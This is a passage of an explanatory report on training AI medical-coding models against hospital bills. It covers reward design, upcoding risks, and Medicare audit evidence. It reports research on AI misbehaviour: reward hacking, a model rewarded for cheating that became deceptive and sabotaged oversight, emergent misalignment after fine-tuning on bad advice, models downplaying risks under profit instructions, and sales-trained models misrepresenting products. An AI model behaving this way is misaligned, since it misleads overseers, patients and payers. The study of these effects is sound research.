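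This could matter for septicaemia with an MCC, which the researchers describe as a frequent DRG that is often easy to assign, but harder when the summary emphasises something else, such as a urinary tract infection. The resident whom Dafny interviewed had described coding staff asking for the diagnosis to be changed from urinary tract infection to septicaemia. The model is rewarded for choosing septicaemia wherever the Boston hospital billed for it, and the study cannot show which of those bills were right.

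Developers call a reward "verifiable" when a program can check the answer. A mathematical answer that passes the check is correct, but a DRG code that passes has been shown only to match the bill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that, in medicine generally, a checkable reward makes the training signal measurable but does not make the learned behaviour clinically appropriate.

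### Rewards for a whole list of codes

A stay has one DRG but often a dozen or more diagnosis and procedure codes, so a reward has to balance codes that the model misses against codes it adds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, used the F1 score. If precision (P) is the share of the model's codes that are on the bill, and recall (R) is the share of the bill's codes that the model found, then

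F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose the bill has ten codes and the model lists ten, of which six match. Its F1 is 0.60. If it adds an eleventh code, F1 rises to 0.67 if the code is on the bill and falls to 0.57 if it is not. Adding the code raises the expected reward if the chance that it is on the bill is above 30%, or half the current F1. A model can therefore gain by adding codes that are more likely to be wrong than right, which a human coder may not do.

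The results show fewer extra codes than this arithmetic might suggest. The table gives precision and recall for the larger of Wang and colleagues' two models, measured against the billed codes in MIMIC-IV.

| Training stage | All codes: precision | All codes: recall | 50 commonest codes: precision | 50 commonest codes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 58.5% | 46.8% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| F1 reward | 63.7% | 54.2% | 75.9% | 71.5% |
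| F1 reward with hints | 63.0% | 55.0% | 73.2% | 73.7% |

The F1 reward improved both precision and recall on the full set of codes, but on the 50 most common codes it raised precision and lowered recall.

The last stage instead encouraged the model to add codes. Wang and colleagues collected the billed codes that the model had missed and put some of them into the prompts for the next round of training, with an instruction to include them. The prompts labelled these codes "confirmed applicable", but the only confirmation was that the hospital had billed them. The researchers gave no comparable hints about codes that the model had wrongly added, although the F1 reward still penalised those. For the most common codes, recall rose by 2.2 percentage points compared with the F1 reward alone, and precision fell by 2.7. The researchers suggest that future rewards could put more weight on recall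 for rare codes, but warn that this could encourage the model to add too many.

### Experts as the standard

Developers can avoid copying a hospital's bills by having experts code the visits again. Oracle, which sells record software to hospitals, did this for ProFees, a system that assigns visit levels. For *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 216 real visits. A professional coder had already confirmed or corrected each doctor's code to produce the final bill. Oracle's expert then coded the visits again and agreed with the final billing code on only 52 of the 117 visits used for development and 54 of the 99 used for testing, so a model that reproduced the bills perfectly would have scored about 55% on the test.

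Two trained people disagreed this often partly because choosing a visit level requires judgement. A visit qualifies for a level only if at least two of the three elements of complexity (problems, data and risk) reach it, and a coder has to decide, for example, whether a chronic illness is stable or getting worse. Nassar and colleagues report how often the expert disagreed with the bills but not whether the expert's codes were usually higher or lower.

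ProFees uses OpenAI's general model GPT-4o without retraining it. The system retrieves three similar visits with the expert's reasoning, has the model rate the three elements, and then has it check each rating against a list of common errors. It runs this process three times and takes a majority vote, choosing the lower rating in a tie, which slightly favours a lower bill. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a code. ProFees was about 37 percentage points more accurate than a commercial rule-based tool and about 5 points more accurate than the best single prompt. The published results include these differences but not the accuracy itself. The same expert labelled the development and test visits, so the test measures how well ProFees reproduces one person's judgement.

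The scribe company Ambience used reinforcement learning to train a model for diagnosis coding. Ambience Healthcare (2025) announced that it had trained the model with an OpenAI service and tested it on cases that at least four clinicians had labelled by consensus. Brendan Fortuner, Ambience's head of engineering, said in *Cracking the Medical Code*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the reward was the F1 score for exact code matches. The model's input was a transcript of the visit, which contains more detail than the doctor's note.

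Fortuner put the F1 of untuned models at about 35% and that of doctors at about 45%. The tuned model scored 12 points higher than the 18 physicians in the company's comparison, a relative gain of 27%. Experts agreed with one another only 80% to 85% of the time by the same measure, which Fortuner treats as the ceiling. Ambience both ran the test and sells the product. The interview also covers "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better, and how the company responded.

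An expert panel is less influenced by one hospital's billing habits, but it can still have habits common across the profession. Experts who have spent years coding under American payment rules may look hardest for the conditions that increase payment.

Ambience's product also changes the usual order by identifying the codes before the note is written. The scribe uses the codes to draft the note, which the doctor then reviews. If a code is wrong, the draft may contain wording that supports it. A coder or later model checking the code against the note would then find that they agree, even though the note is not independent evidence for the code. Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience launches AI-powered ICD-10 coding assistant for inpatient care* reports that the company also uses reinforcement learning for its hospital product, which has guardrails meant to keep suggestions within CMS guidelines and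 audit requirements.

### Synthetic notes built from codes

A developer can also choose the codes first and create notes to fit them. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), at the health data company Veradigm and the data software company Snowflake, did this in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, mainly to avoid exposing patients' records. For diagnosis coding, they extracted general descriptions of the structure and style of real documents, leaving out patient details. They then picked a diagnosis code at random, added other codes that could plausibly occur with it, and had a language model write a matching note. A second step went through the note line by line and assigned the final codes, with the evidence for each.

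After training on such notes, the F1 score of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 rose from 0.180 to 0.704 for exact diagnosis codes and from 0.193 to 0.736 for procedure codes.

Random selection weakens the link between payment and how often a code appears, because no hospital decided which diagnoses to record. Billing habits could still affect the data through the style of the source documents or the language model's choice of accompanying codes. The main weakness is that the test notes were also synthetic. A note written to fit a code usually contains clear evidence for it, while a real chart may contain a borderline blood result, a copied diagnosis and conflicting opinions from two doctors.

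### Revenue as a measure of success

None of these developers reports using dollars as a reward, but some researchers judge coding models by their effect on revenue. *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement* compared two OpenAI models with human coders on the cases of 100 newborns in a neonatal intensive care unit who did not need help with breathing. The researchers had not trained the models for the task, but gave them all the physicians' notes and a standard list of diagnoses. Two neonatologists judged the diagnoses without knowing whether each came from a model or a coder.

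The better model, o3-mini, was right 79.1% of the time and the coders 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model's correct diagnoses implied $5.71 million in revenue over a year, 18% more than the coders' $4.82 million. Two sources of codes with similar accuracy can therefore lead to quite different payments, depending on which diagnoses each gets right.

The neonatologists had confirmed the diagnoses behind the higher figure, so the study supports the argument that coders miss real conditions. But it does not show that a hospital would earn 18% more in practice. The sample was small and came from one unit, and the projection for the model excludes its wrong diagnoses, which a hospital might also bill.

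Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, went a step further and proposed that training itself could give more weight to codes associated with expensive stays. They tested six existing models on 19,827 stays from MIMIC-IV and scored the errors with a formula that can be written as

risk score = DRG weight × (missed codes + ½ × extra codes)

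where each code counts in proportion to the average DRG weight of the stays in which it appears. An extra code counts half as much as a missed one because, in their reasoning, a missed code can directly lose revenue, while an extra code only creates a risk of trouble in an audit. This is a reasonable way to describe a hospital's finances. But if developers trained a model to lower this score, it would learn that a false diagnosis is half as bad as an omitted one. For someone who later uses the record to study disease, there is no reason for that difference.

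### Clinicians' edits as a training signal

When doctors and coders accept, change or delete a coding tool's suggestions, they give the developer cheap new labels. In the podcast interview, Ben Shahshahani, the chief AI officer of the Cleveland Clinic, said that hospitals have logs of the original codes and of what reviewers challenged, changed and finally approved. He described these logs as a human baseline for judging AI, not as training data. In Fortuner's account, the training relies on expert panels. Neither Shahshahani nor Fortuner gives an example of a coding model trained on clinicians' edits.

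The effect of such training would depend on how carefully people review the suggestions. Let p be the chance that a suggested code is right and d the chance that a doctor deletes a wrong one, and suppose that doctors always keep the right ones. Then

chance of acceptance = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

In a hypothetical example, a suggested code has a 30% chance of being right and doctors catch 40% of wrong codes. They would accept the suggestion 72% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), so a reward for acceptance could favour suggestions that are usually wrong. A diagnosis that the tool failed to suggest would appear in the log only if the doctor added it.

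Final approval is no better as a measure of truth, because it combines the decisions of the doctor, the coder and the insurer. A model rewarded for approved codes would learn which diagnoses insurers pay for without dispute. Shahshahani also said that the Cleveland Clinic does not want AI to add unnecessary diagnoses, because overcoding carries penalties. If a developer included these penalties in the reward, they could offset the incentive to add codes, but auditors examine only some claims, often years later.

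### The case for coding models

Human coding is error-prone. Nassar and colleagues cite a federal estimate that Medicare wrongly paid $6.7 billion for office visits and similar services in 2010, 21% of its spending on them, because of incorrect codes or poor documentation. They also cite an analysis that found nearly 9% of primary care visits in Florida were undercoded, resulting in about $114 million in lost revenue. A system that applies the same rules to every chart could reduce both kinds of error. It could also make the remaining errors easier to find, because a faulty rule would repeat the same mistake.

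Models can assign billing codes well when they have the right tools. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* reports a test on 500 emergency visits. The model first described the diagnosis in plain language and then chose a code from a list of real examples. With this lookup step, it performed as well as or better than humans.

An explanation can also make a code easier to audit. Corti, which sells a coding system in the United States and Europe, says its product links each code to the clinical evidence and highlights ambiguities. A link to a line in the chart is more useful than a general justification like DRG-Sapphire's, because a reviewer can check that line. But these links are not always right. In the study by Cook and colleagues, F1 fell from 0.704 to 0.629 when the model had to identify the supporting evidence as well as the code.

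Consistency also has a drawback, because a model that always chooses the higher-paying reading of an ambiguous note would do so at every hospital that uses it.

### Overcoding and undercoding errors

A single accuracy figure cannot show such a preference. Two models that each got the visit level wrong for 20 patients in 100 would both be 80% accurate, even if one billed too much for ten and too little for ten while the other billed too much for all 20. Nassar and colleagues explain that systematic overcoding creates legal risk and systematic undercoding loses revenue, but they report only exact matches because, they argue, insurers accept or reject the exact code.

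Chen and colleagues count missed codes and extra codes separately. The best of their six models missed about 138,000 billed codes and added about 103,000 that were not on the bill. In all six, between 33% and 36% of errors were extra codes related to a code on the bill. For the best model, these extra codes were split almost evenly between codes associated with cheap stays and codes associated with expensive stays, which suggests that it did not particularly favour the latter.

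That reassurance is limited, because a code that often appears in expensive stays does not necessarily make them expensive. Chen and colleagues removed 20 such codes, one at a time, from claims that listed them as secondary diagnoses. For only six of the codes did removal change the DRG in any case. Removing the code for pneumonia caused by a ventilator never did, probably because other codes already put those patients in a costly DRG. Anaemia from acute blood loss had a much lower payment index, but removing its code changed the DRG in 8.6% of cases. Detecting upcoding would have required checking whether the extra codes raised the payment.

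Their count also uses the bill as the standard, as do the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report. If a hospital billed an unsupported MCC and the model left it out, both studies would record a missed code. If the hospital forgot to bill a real condition and the model found it, both would record an extra code.

Experts can correct this only if they look for missing codes as well as false ones. Cook and colleagues had clinical experts approve or reject the codes their labelling process proposed for a subset of the synthetic charts, and treated the approved codes as the truth. The experts could remove false codes this way, but any condition the process had overlooked would stay uncoded.

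None of these evaluations both had clinicians identify a model's errors from real charts and reported how often those errors raised or lowered the payment. The neonatal study came closest, since it used blinded neonatologists and calculated payments. But it did not calculate payments for the model's wrong diagnoses separately from its correct ones, which would have shown how much of any extra revenue came from overcoding.

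## Whether learned billing patterns become a wider goal

Training that rewards a medical coding model for matching hospital bills may teach it to add diagnoses that the chart does not support. This habit could affect only notes and codes. But hospitals may also use the model to advise doctors and patients, where it would do far more harm if training had also taught it to prefer whatever benefits the hospital. Finding that a model adds unsupported diagnoses would not be enough to show that it has this preference. Most experiments on how training on one task changes a model's behavior on others have used data unrelated to billing.

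### What each claim would require

People who worry that medical AI will "learn to bill" may mean any of three things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What the model might do for the woman with pneumonia | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern copying | Write "acute on chronic" when her heart failure is only chronic | On similar records, its errors mostly raise the payment, judged against clinicians' reading of the charts |
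| Institutional preference | Recommend the more profitable of two reasonable treatments | In new medical tasks that do not mention money, it favours the hospital more than the same model trained on corrected records |
| Revenue goal | Drop "acute on chronic" and look for another diagnosis once the payment rules change | Its choices follow the money when the rules change, in many kinds of task |

Copying billing patterns is close to what developers train coding models to do. Wang and colleagues, who trained models on hospital bills, say that imitation teaches models "the empirical ICD code distribution", which includes whatever billing habits shaped it. But an appendix to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that billing tools at many hospitals could learn the same link between codes and payment and raise bills together, a combined effect that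 tests of any single tool would miss.

A billing habit can even cost the hospital money. Suppose a doctor asks the model whether the woman can go home a day early. If the model has learned to overstate severity, it may treat her heart failure as acute and advise another night. Medicare pays the hospital by diagnosis-related group (DRG), so the extra night would add costs but usually no payment. A model with a revenue goal would record the acute heart failure and still advise sending her home. To tell a habit from a goal, researchers need tasks in which exaggerating illness and earning money lead to different answers.

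### Profit instructions in the prompt

The closest experiment on institutional preference changed models' instructions, not their training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight language models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace injuries that rose from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a company expert's reassurance. In some trials, the prompt also included a paragraph that made maximising profitability the model's primary objective and warned against both escalating routine matters and missing serious ones.

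The 3,600 trials covered a control condition and two versions of the profit instruction. The main version raised the share of judgments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the same risks as less severe. The effect varied greatly between models, exceeding 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but near zero for the Qwen, Gemini and Claude models. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length.

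So repeated the test in five other industries with four models. In healthcare, dismissive judgments rose from 52.5% to 58.3%, or from 63 to 70 of 120 trials. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.436), but the healthcare test was also too small to rule out a real effect. A common rule of thumb for the number of trials each condition needs is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the shift that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. With 120 trials and a starting rate near 50%, d is about 18 points, three times the shift that So observed. All five industries together showed a rise of 12.0 points, from 53.8% to 65.8%.

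It is less clear that profit was the cause. In a further test, a plain instruction to maximise profit raised dismissive judgments by 8.3 points, while a safety objective had almost no effect (0.6 points). But the phrase "sound business judgment" also raised dismissive judgments by 7.2 points, and "reasonable diligence" raised them by 6.1, although the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Although So counts both phrases as profit-serving, neither mentions profit, so some of the shift may come from wording that makes the model respond as a manager would.

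The experiment shows an effect of instructions, because the models' parameters were the same in every trial. A hospital could cause a similar problem by putting a revenue target in the prompt of a model trained on flawless records. Researchers could attribute a preference to billing data only if they found it without such a target in the prompt.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models for commercial success. The models wrote competing sales pitches for real products, simulated customers chose between the pitches, and training reinforced the winners. When training also used the customers' comments, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for the Llama model and from 0.91% to 1.27% for the Qwen model. Both absolute increases were small, although the first is 14% in relative terms. The same kind of training for social media reduced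 disinformation in the Llama model's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. The sales results support the idea that rewarding sales can encourage false claims, but they don't show that the models would favour a seller in another task, because El and Zou measured misrepresentation in the task they had trained.

### Bad medical advice that changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data can affect its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

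Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with health advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. They tested the copies on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong advice gave such answers. The researchers also tried other subjects, and a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. On average across all the subjects, subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

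Nearly a quarter of the test prompts concerned health, so some of the health-trained model's bad answers may have been the kind it was trained to write. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on medical data gave misaligned answers in 26.8% of 1,344 responses to prompts outside its training domain.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens such features because they make the bad advice more likely,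 and that the features then affect other answers.

The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment differed between experiments. In OpenAI's tests, a training mixture with 25% subtly wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, although the model's answers had not yet changed at that level.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% wrong. When 90% of the health data was obviously wrong, 71 of about 100 answers to health questions were dangerous. The number fell to 7 when half the data was wrong and to none when a quarter was. The paper contradicts itself about whether 10% to 25% of bad data does serious harm, but these figures suggest it does not. For models trained on financial advice, "evil" answers to non-financial questions appeared only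 when at least 75% of the data was wrong. The published table for the wider effects of health data repeats the finance figures exactly, so it cannot show whether the same is true of models trained on health data.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found an effect at a much lower dose. They mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction dataset and measured how often a model under pressure contradicted its own answer to a neutral question. With 1% wrong answers, a Qwen model's honesty score fell by 25% from its level before fine-tuning, and a Llama model's fell by 8%. On another test, the Llama model's deception rate did not rise steadily with the share of bad data. It was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Small doses can apparently matter for some models and measures, but there is no dependable threshold.

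Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two, but training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. They note that their test questions about safety and harm overlap with the content of the medical data. Seven of the 12 models also did worse on a separate test of truthfulness after the medical training. Larger models were more affected, and stopping the training early often prevented the loss of truthfulness while keeping most of the trained skill.

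Careless comparisons can also exaggerate these effects. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly after training on good examples, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. Length could also distort comparisons of clinical notes, since an upcoded note may be longer than a corrected one.

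### How upcoded notes differ from bad advice

Bad medical advice contradicts what a language model has learned about medicine, and following it could hurt the person who asked. An upcoded note is usually plausible. The woman's summary might wrongly describe her heart failure as "acute on chronic", but thousands of accurate summaries contain the same phrase. Unless her test results or treatment contradict it, nothing in the text distinguishes the false statement from a true one. The distortion may be visible only across many charts, as a diagnosis that appears too often. Much of the extra coding is also accurate.

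Upcoded notes also come mixed with many good ones. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 4.5% of Hospital B's records contained the false code. That is far below the 25% share of bad health advice that changed GPT-4o's answers, but close to the 5% that changed its internal features and above the 1% that affected the Qwen model's honesty. These comparisons are loose because a false code is a much smaller part of a record than a wrong answer is of a question-and-answer pair.

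The apparent purpose of the data seems to matter as well. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that insecure code did not cause broad misalignment in Betley's experiments when the prompts said the code was for education. A clinical note has the ordinary purpose of describing a patient, and it rarely shows any sign that someone wanted to deceive an insurer. A model may therefore be unlikely to associate it with dishonest characters in other text.

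Learned billing patterns could still become a wider goal. Subtle errors generalized at least as well as obvious ones in OpenAI's experiments, so plausibility alone does not prevent this. Some upcoded notes also contradict themselves, for example by diagnosing acute respiratory failure in a patient who is breathing normally. A few such notes could have a disproportionate effect. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on bad career advice, about 45% of its test answers were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

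Training a model with rewards might also affect it differently from training it on notes. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. A medical coding model rewarded for producing billed codes that the record doesn't support is somewhat similar, although it has only matched its targets and may have no sign that they are wrong.

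How far any effect would spread depends partly on why emergent misalignment happens, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes as contested. If bad data causes misalignment by strengthening a dishonest persona, upcoded notes might have no wider effect unless they strengthen that persona too. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts whose internal representation was closest to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmful answers. Changing the format of the data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

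By this account, training on upcoded discharge summaries would affect a model's chats with patients less than its work on tasks that resemble clinical paperwork, such as writing a referral or a letter to an insurer. A test that used only general chat questions could therefore miss an institutional preference in the tasks a hospital would use the model for. Li and colleagues did not test clinical notes, so this remains a prediction.

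### Inferring values from clinical decisions

To test for an institutional preference, researchers need to measure which decision a model favours when more than one is medically reasonable. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical values with ValuePrism, a test of 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma has two recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging the patient.

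For each recommendation, labels that physicians reviewed show whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) four values: autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. Let Δ be the label of the first recommendation minus that of the second, and p the share of answers that choose the first. The method then finds the weights w that best fit the choices:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁Δ(autonomy) + w₂Δ(benefit) + w₃Δ(avoiding harm) + w₄Δ(justice)

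The researchers put every dilemma to 12 models ten times each and to 25 American physicians once. Physicians often disagreed with one another, but a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Most models' estimated priorities fell within the physicians' range. Four models were outliers and gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

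The four values don't include the hospital's income, so these results don't measure the effect of billing. Researchers could measure it by writing new cases and adding a fifth term, w₅Δ(income), where Δ(income) is +1 if the first recommendation earns the hospital more and −1 if it earns less. If the medical values were evenly balanced and w₅ were 0.4, the model would choose the first recommendation about 60% of the time when that recommendation earned the hospital more and 40% when it earned less.

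The new cases would have to distinguish a preference for revenue from a preference for active treatment, because operations and scans often pay better than waiting. One solution is to use each case twice and change only the patient's insurance. An extra day in hospital can earn money under a contract that pays by the day but usually loses money under a DRG. If the model's advice changes with the insurance, medical caution cannot explain the difference. The patient's own costs would have to stay the same in both versions, since a good doctor might take those into account.

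Estimates of a model's values also depend on how people label the cases. When other physicians relabelled ValuePrism's dilemmas, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. Comparing two versions of one model should therefore be more reliable than estimating a weight for either version alone.

### An experiment that would test the link

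Searches found no experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on upcoded records and then tested it on other tasks. The closest was the synthetic-note project by Cook and colleagues, who reported only coding accuracy. A direct test would start with charts whose diagnoses clinicians had checked against test results and treatment. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of one model on different versions of those charts.

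| Version of the charts | Effect it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| Checked diagnoses, in plain wording | Training on clinical records in general |
| Same charts, with real conditions described more fully where that raises the payment | Fuller documentation |
| Same charts, with false diagnoses that raise the payment | Upcoding |
| Same charts, with as many false diagnoses that do not raise the payment | Errors in general |

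Comparing the two versions with false diagnoses is essential. If both made the model less honest, the cause would be wrong data and not billing. The effect of payment would be

payment effect = result with paying errors − result with non-paying errors

The DRG rules would let researchers keep the errors nearly identical in the two versions. A second major complication or comorbidity (MCC) adds nothing to the payment, so researchers could insert the same false MCCs into charts without an MCC for the upcoded version and into charts that already have one for the other version. Patients in the second group would be sicker on average, so the researchers would also have to match the two groups as closely as possible on other signs of illness.

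All versions should have the same format and similar length, given what Rao and colleagues found. The researchers should vary the share of upcoded charts, perhaps from 1% to 50%, and repeat the training with different random seeds and model sizes. They should also save the model at several stages, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that some side effects appeared only late in training.

Clinicians would test for pattern copying by judging the diagnoses each model proposes for new charts from the same hospitals, without knowing which model proposed them. The paired insurance cases, some written as notes and letters, would test for a preference for the institution. Neither the prompts nor the added training data should tell the model to protect the hospital's income.

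To test for a revenue goal, the researchers could give the models a new price list that makes a previously valuable diagnosis worthless and a different one valuable. A model with only a habit would keep adding the old diagnosis, while a model with a revenue goal would switch. But a model might also switch because it took the price list as an instruction, so the upcoded model would have to switch more than the others and also favour revenue in tasks outside medicine. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) would provide one such task, using simulated markets in which language models sell expert services and can overtreat or overcharge customers. For longer tasks within medicine, *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) describes Medi-Sim, a simulator in which coding, capacity and revenue affect one another.

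The test would need many different cases. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 independent decisions for each version of the model. Asking the same 50 questions 32 times would not provide them, because models nearly always repeat their answers. Presenting each case twice, once with each kind of insurance, would reduce the number needed, because each case would serve as its own control.

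## How to detect billing influence in records and models

A hospital that already uses an AI model cannot wait for that experiment, but it can check its own records and the model's answers for billing influence. It should check the records first, because a model that repeats a chart's errors will look accurate if its answers are scored against that same chart.

### Random and targeted chart audits

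In chart validation, a reviewer reads the notes behind a code and decides whether they support it. If the reviewer draws codes at random, the share that fail is an estimate of the error rate for all the codes. That figure leaves out patients who should have had the code and did not. To count them as well, a hospital also has to sample charts without the code:

true rate = (share coded × share of coded patients with the disease) + (share uncoded × share of uncoded patients with the disease)

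For Hospital B in the earlier example, this gives 13.5% × 66.7% + 86.5% × 1.2%, or about 10%, which is the true rate. The second sample takes more work to review because only about one in 86 of B's uncoded patients has the disease. A reviewer who read 300 of their charts would find three or four cases.

Federal auditors often look for overpayments, and they can find more by sampling codes that are probably wrong. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined high-risk codes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. The auditors sampled 271 enrollee-years, each covering one member for one year. Medical records did not support the codes in 247 of them (91%). The auditors estimated that the insurer was overpaid by at least $7 million for 2018 and 2019. The insurer disputed some of the findings.

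Other targeted audits had almost the same failure rate. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2024) reports failures in 192 of 210 cases at Blue Care Network of Michigan, and HHS OIG's audit of the same name (2025) reports 218 of 240 at a Humana plan in Louisiana. WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) explains that the Louisiana sample took 30 cases from each of eight groups of diagnoses, and that most of the errors were past conditions coded as current ones. The similar rates probably reflect how the auditors choose codes more than how each insurer behaves. None of these rates can be used to estimate how many of an insurer's codes are wrong overall.

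Auditors who examine broader samples find both overpayments and underpayments. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes* covered another Humana contract and was not limited to high-risk diagnoses. In a sample of 200 patients, the auditors found some underpayments of thousands of dollars and a net overpayment of $249,279, according to the Miami Herald. That is about $1,250 per patient, compared with about $2,840 per enrollee-year in the Alabama sample. In 90 other audits, CMS found $22.5 million in overpayments and $10.5 million in underpayments, according to KFF Health News. Of the 15 UnitedHealthcare plans in that group, eight were overpaid and seven were underpaid.

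Blue Care Network objected that the inspector general had ignored underpayments, and that the auditors had counted codes as unsupported when nobody could find the medical record. The first objection matters when using the results to correct a dataset, because a targeted audit removes false codes but doesn't add missing ones. The insurer disputed only 13 individual enrollee-years, and even if it was right about all of them, at least 85% of the sample would still have failed.

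A failure rate also depends on which documents the reviewer may use. In the review of UnitedHealth's home visits that Parduhn reported, the consultancy FTI at first could not support 17 diagnoses from the visit record alone. UnitedHealth, which paid for the review, then searched the patients' wider history, and FTI accepted 12 of the 17, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth*. If the other five were the only failures, the visit record alone would have supported about 89% of the diagnoses, compared with the published figure of almost 97%. Both methods are reasonable, but a model developer comparing two audits needs to know which one each auditor used.

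### The audits of September 2026 and the CMS programme

The inspector general posted audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin on 15 September 2026, and of a UnitedHealthcare plan in Texas on 28 September. The titles in HHS OIG's *What's New* (2026) show that all three covered "specific diagnosis codes", so they too are targeted audits. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the first two plans were overpaid by almost $180 million for 2020 and 2021. UnitedHealthcare's share was at least $46.9 million, according to *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million* (Cathell, 2026), and Humana's was $131 million, according to *HHS OIG* (Chastain, 2026).

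CMS has its own audit programme, risk adjustment data validation (RADV), whose future depends on litigation. In February 2023, CMS issued a rule that let it audit a small sample of a contract's members and extrapolate the error to everyone in the contract (described by the actuarial firm Milliman). Humana sued, and a federal court struck the rule down on 25 September 2025. By then CMS had announced that it would audit every contract every year and finish the audits for 2020 to 2024 by early 2026. The law firm Mintz (2025) doubted that this would be worthwhile if CMS could not extrapolate. The first batch of audits for payment year 2019 had covered only 45 contracts, listed in CMS's *Payment Year 2019 RADV Questions and Answers* (2025).

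The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*. Veradigm's *CMS Appeals Court Ruling on Medicare Advantage RADV* says the ruling also affects the inspector general's audits, so it is unclear how much of the September estimates the government can collect. The dispute was ongoing in late October 2026, when Analysis Group (2026) warned that extrapolating from a small sample to tens of thousands of members could magnify even minor statistical errors.

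Part of the case concerns what the correct error rate is. CMS sets the payment for each condition from claims in traditional Medicare, most of which auditors have not checked. Suppose a disease adds $10,000 a year to a patient's costs, but a fifth of the people with its code in traditional Medicare do not have the disease and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per code is then $8,000, and CMS would pay insurers that amount. An insurer whose codes were all correct would receive an extra $8,000 for each patient who cost an extra $10,000. In 2012 CMS agreed to adjust for this, and in 2018 it proposed to drop the adjustment, citing its own study, which found no effect on payment. Insurers criticized the study's statistics and CMS abandoned the study, but the final rule still left the adjustment out, according to WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important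 Implications* (2025).

### Diagnoses without the expected care

A discordance test looks for diagnoses that appear without the tests, treatment or outcomes that would normally go with them. It needs no chart reviewer, so a researcher can run it on millions of records. The inspector general uses such tests to choose the codes for targeted audits. In the Michigan audit, they worked like this:

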